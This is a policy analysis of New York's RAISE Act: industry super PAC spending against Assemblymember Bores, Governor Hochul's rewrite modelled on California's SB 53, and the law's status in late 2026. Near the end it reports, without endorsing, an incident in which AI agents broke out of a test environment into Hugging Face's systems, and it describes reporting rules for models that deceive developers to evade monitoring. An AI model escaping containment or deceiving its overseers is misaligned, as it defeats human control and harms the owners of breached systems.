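Leading the Future launched in August 2025, two months after the legislature passed the RAISE Act, with about $100 million in commitments. Its first backers included a16z, the AI search company Perplexity, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025). Conway and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale also supported it. The Revolving Door Project reports that a16z had given $50 million and Andreessen personally another $25 million by July 2026.

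The network's leaders are Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant, and Josh Vlasto, a Democrat and former chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo. In November 2025 they chose Bores as their first target. He had announced the month before that he was running for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. They called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" in a statement quoted in *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* (Bellan, 2025). Bellan describes their plan as a "multibillion-dollar effort", which must be a slip for "multimillion", since the network had little more than $100 million.

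Bores forwarded the threats to his constituents. He told journalists that if the group was going to spend millions against him because he might regulate big technology companies, he was happy for voters to know.

Think Big, one of the network's super PACs, ran the first attack ad in the week of 8 December, criticizing Bores for writing a bill that "hands AI to state regulators". Hochul had sent legislators her redline the same week, so Leading the Future was attacking one of the bill's two sponsors while he was negotiating its text. Still, the ads were election spending, not lobbying. The network was urging Manhattan Democrats not to send Bores to Congress, and it spent most of the money after Hochul had signed the bill.

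The San Francisco Public Press appears to have confused Leading the Future and AIN, two groups that share a funder. It credits Leading the Future with a campaign to get people to "champion responsible AI" through advertising and social media. But those words come from J Strategies' contract, which Transformer had found months earlier among AIN's disclosures, and AIN's ads against the bill were running before Leading the Future existed.

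It also reports that Leading the Future donated to Hochul's reelection campaign. Nothing in the other coverage supports this, and super PACs are generally not allowed to give money to candidates. Dayen lists Conway, who backs Leading the Future, among Hochul's recent donors, so the newspaper may have attributed a supporter's donation to the group.

In 2026 an affiliate of Leading the Future publicly supported SB 315, an Illinois bill similar to the RAISE Act, while AIN criticized it. The Revolving Door Project cites a Puck journalist who took the disagreement as a sign that a16z was hedging its bets.

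Spending on the congressional race soon far exceeded all known spending on the bill. Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against Bores by mid-June 2026, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). The Verge Today reported a final figure of $8.15 million. That was about a third of the network's spending on all races so far that cycle, which NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put at $24 million. Since a16z was one donor among several, its share of the $8.15 million cannot be calculated.

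Bores also had wealthy backers. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a group that favors AI regulation, and political groups that Anthropic partly funded had spent more than $10 million on Bores by mid-June. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million. In the end, the technology-funded groups supporting Bores spent $19.4 million, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. In a statement to Janssen (2026) for *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, Leading the Future put its opponents' total at $21 million and blamed "Anthropic and its allies" for starting the spending war. But its own plan to spend millions against Bores dates from November, three months before Anthropic's donation.

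Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member. Lasher had 39.1% and Bores 35.0% in an early Associated Press count, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

Leading the Future may not deserve credit for the result. Lasher was Nadler's chosen successor, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million promoting him. Including that money, outside groups spent about $18 million against Bores or for Lasher, nearly as much as Bores's allies spent on him. The attacks may have helped Bores by making him nationally known. A critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) thought the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

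In a press statement, Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who want a national framework for AI. The same critic noticed that the group did not celebrate and took this as a sign that it knew it had not beaten Bores, but the statement is weak evidence for that.

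## How the bill was rewritten, and what explains it

While the RAISE Act awaited Hochul's decision, California adopted a milder law that she could copy. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a short report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A violation can cost up to $1 million. SB 53 does not prohibit a company from releasing a model on the grounds that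 it is too dangerous.

Industry lobbying had already shaped SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press reported that, after technology lobbyists complained, late amendments cut the bill's fines, narrowed its protections for employees who report risks, relaxed incident reporting rules and dropped outside audits. Copying the law would bring most of those concessions to New York.

Dayen reported that Hochul sent legislators her redline on Tuesday 9 December. Lapowsky broke the story in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...* after speaking to two people who had read the document, which was SB 53's text with minimal changes. One of them described the governor's message as "Take it or leave it". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise.

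The sponsors won some changes, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. In her signing memo, which the law firm DWT reproduces in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, she called the agreed changes "certain clarifications". That was an understatement, because the chapter amendment repealed the entire text the legislature had passed in June and replaced it with a new one.

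Legislators introduced the amendment in the Assembly on 6 January 2026 and in the Senate on 8 January. The Senate passed it on 28 January and the Assembly on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53 did.

The amendment came slightly late. The June version was due to take effect on 19 March, and Gounardes's spokesman, Billy Richling, had told the San Francisco Public Press that if legislators missed that date, they were "not doing our jobs correctly". The amendment did not reach Hochul until 20 March, and the stricter version was technically in force for eight days, though there is no sign that anyone enforced it.

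### What changed

The table compares the June bill, the redline and the final law (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The redline is unpublished, so its column is based on press accounts and the text of SB 53.

| | As passed, June 2025 | Redline, December 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as redline |
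| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, on evidence of increased risk | Within 15 days, mostly after harm | Within 72 hours, mostly after harm |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in compute | No special rule | No special rule |
| Oversight office | No new office | No new office reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

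The final law also weakened the attorney general's powers in less conspicuous ways. The June bill would have let her ask a court to order a developer to stop breaking the law and demand a nearly unredacted copy of its safety plan. The final law provides only for fines, and it requires developers to keep the redacted material for five years but gives her no right to see it. It also drops the requirement that developers keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

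Legislators, not Hochul, removed outside audits and employee protections from the bill. They did so before the June vote, although Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists both among the provisions that the amendment removed. SB 53, the California law that New York was copying, protects employees who report catastrophic risks, so New York's law does less on this point. Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026), as Bores had, that existing New York law may already cover these employees.

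One of Lapowsky's sources complained that dropping the distillation rule "let China off the hook", since the rule was meant to reach companies like DeepSeek. That overstates the rule's reach, because even under the rule, a company that only distilled other developers' models would have had no duties until it passed the $100 million total.

Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and a developer must now report once it has reason to believe one has happened. They also got tougher wording for the safety plans, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins*. California asks developers to describe how they "approach" various risks, while New York asks them to describe "in detail" how they handle them. The attorney general can fine a large developer for breaking its own plan, and specific promises are easier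 to enforce. But developers write these plans themselves, so a cautious developer can promise very little.

The third gain was the new office, since named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Large developers must register with it, disclose their major owners and pay its running costs. It can also write rules, including new reporting requirements, which California's agency cannot do. The higher fine for repeat violations was apparently also a concession, because DWT mentions reports that Hochul had wanted a flat $1 million.

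### A theft that has hurt nobody yet

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer discovers the theft the next morning. As far as anyone knows, the thief has not used the model.

Under the June bill, a developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the homeland security division. In the New York State Senate's final print of that bill, theft of model weights counted as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Theft of a dangerous model would surely have met that test. Theft of a model with no dangerous abilities might not have, although the San Francisco Public Press calls the duty to report unconditional.

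If the redline kept SB 53's definition, it would not have required the developer to report the theft alone. Under SB 53, theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If someone used the stolen copy to poison people six months later, the developer would have had 15 days to report after discovering this.

The developer would not have to report the theft under the final law either. The 72-hour deadline applies to the same short list of incidents as in SB 53, so it would start only once the developer had reason to believe the theft had led to an injury. By then a warning would be much less useful, and the developer might never learn that the attacker had used its model. A separate 24-hour rule for imminent danger doesn't help, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents.

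The answer could be different if the model escaped by itself. Even if nobody has been hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring if the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke such behavior. Lapowsky overlooks this exception in stating that the new language requires disclosure only after harm has occurred.

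Richling told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors had written their rule on stolen weights specifically to close California's loophole. Hochul's office insisted on the California version. "We could not get them to see our point of view," Gounardes said. He and Bores kept their deadline but lost most of the early warnings it was meant to speed up.

### Why Hochul changed the bill

Industry pressure probably explains much of the rewrite, but most of the evidence is about the technology industry in general, and little is about a16z in particular.

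Hochul's memo gave a brief explanation, objecting that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair criticism of the ban on "unreasonable" risk, and Jack Clark of Anthropic had made a similar complaint about the definition of a safety incident. But it cannot explain why the fine was cut from $10 million to $1 million, since both amounts are equally specific. Nor can it explain the switch from computing spending to revenue, since a company can measure either about as easily.

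She also said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. This explains much more of the rewrite, since every deletion in the redline follows from copying SB 53. Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC, the trade group that had urged a veto in June, told Fox News that alignment would "help create a de facto national standard".

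But two states' laws can be compatible without being identical. A company that reported a stolen model to New York within 72 hours would not have broken any California rule. SB 53 already bound the largest developers, so copying it would mainly have let New York's attorney general punish them too. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing the redline and vetoing the bill.

AI companies and startups had also been urging Hochul to align the bill more closely with SB 53, Axios reported, and Dayen noted that Tech:NYC had told The New York Times it wanted the same. Phillips-Robins and Singer reasonably infer that she probably chose SB 53 because it was less likely to provoke the industry. Public opinion would not have pushed her toward SB 53, since polls cited by the San Francisco Public Press found that 84% of New Yorkers favored the RAISE Act.

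Still, Hochul did not simply write what Tech:NYC asked for. Lapowsky's sources said that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and that the redline went further than it had asked. Tech:NYC may have wanted a bill closer to California's without wanting to adopt all of California's text.

Gounardes is the best witness to a16z's influence, since he named the firm when he described the pressure he and Bores felt from venture capitalists during the negotiations. He knew firsthand what opponents were doing to legislators, but could only infer what moved the governor. The redline's revenue threshold came with the rest of SB 53, so its match with the preference of a16z's Matt Perault doesn't show that the firm was behind it.

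The other theory is that Leading the Future frightened Hochul by attacking Bores. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," one of Lapowsky's sources said. Bores told Rolling Stone, in remarks relayed by Fox News, that he had taken the campaign against him as "a message to the governor" that she might be next. The timing is only suggestive. The first attack ad ran in the week of the redline, probably too late to have caused it, but the network had announced in November that it would target Bores, and Hochul, who was facing reelection herself, had good reason to notice. However, the source was inferring Hochul's motive from her redline, and Bores was describing what he thought the network intended.

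Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions" and that the governor judges bills on their merits. Any governor's office would likely say this. The denial also covers only donations, and a politician could fear a super PAC that has never given her money.

The threat that federal law would preempt, or override, state AI laws is a weaker explanation. President Trump signed an order against such laws on 11 December, two days after the redline, and had said earlier that week that he would. Hochul might have hoped that a milder law would attract less attention from Washington, and some people had suggested SB 53 as a model for a national standard. But a leaked draft of the order had named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer, so copying it was a poor way to avoid that attention. Hochul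 was also defiant in public, writing on X after the deal that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI".

### What a16z and AIN got instead of a veto

AIN had asked New Yorkers to demand a veto, and a16z had backed lobbying for one. They didn't get the veto, but they did get rid of the release ban, the provision most likely to keep a powerful open model off the market, and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The revenue threshold also exempts a company such as Safe Superintelligence, in which a16z has invested, from the law's main duties while its revenue is low.

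The American Innovators Network also wrote, in its statement thanking Hochul for her amendments, that "we ultimately share the intent of the RAISE Act", though its earlier campaign had shown little sign of this. The group called a federal framework "absolutely essential".

The amendments could cover small companies that the June bill did not. A startup that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is now a frontier developer, whatever the training costs, and must publish a report on the model and disclose critical safety incidents. Under the June bill, it would have had no duties until it had spent more than $100 million. Computing used for later modifications also counts toward the operations threshold, and Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them. More startups may reach the threshold as computing gets cheaper. The duties are light,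 and the act's fines for breaking them apply only to large frontier developers. But AIN had warned for months that the bill would eventually cover startups, and then it praised the version that was more likely to do so.

a16z's own view of the outcome is unclear. Route Fifty quotes both sponsors on the deal but nobody from the firm. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

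The sponsors also claimed victory. Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said that they had proved California's SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes was right about reporting deadlines, fines for repeat violations and the regulator's powers, but California's law does more for whistleblowers. The final New York law was also much weaker than the bill he and Bores had passed in June.

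### The law in late 2026

New York is preparing to enforce the act. On 10 November 2026, DIGIT opened an online portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The public will not see the incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2028, DIGIT will send anonymized information about those reports to the governor and legislative leaders each year.

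DIGIT's power to write rules could restore some of what the sponsors lost. For example, the office might require developers to report stolen model weights even if no one has been hurt. A developer could reasonably object that the legislature deliberately left such thefts out of the law.

Commentators disagree about how exposed the act is to a federal challenge. Trump's order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and in April DWT thought that New York's and California's could be "prime targets". Phillips-Robins and Singer were less worried in February. They pointed out that the published order no longer mentioned SB 53, and doubted that the Federal Communications Commission, which the order asks to consider a national disclosure standard, has the authority to override state AI laws. They considered Congress the main threat. The White House has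 since urged Congress to preempt state laws, but by mid-November neither Congress nor a court had stopped New York's preparations.

Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a stricter bill, the "RAISE Act 2.0", at the end of October, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It would apply to frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years. This would bring back a spending test and cover rich companies that have nothing to sell yet. State-licensed examiners would check developers' safety practices and risk assessments. Developers would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, and would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk. DIGIT could limit the computing power developers use for training and automated research, and the attorney general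 could ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York.

Supporters of the new bill point to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents broke out of a company's internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company might not have had to report this even if the final RAISE Act had been in force. If nobody was physically injured, the duty to report would probably have depended on whether the agents had deceived their developer. The June 2025 bill covered incidents in which a model acted without a user's request, if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm.

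New York bills lapse at the end of each two-year legislative term, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the new bill unless the legislature acts on it before January.
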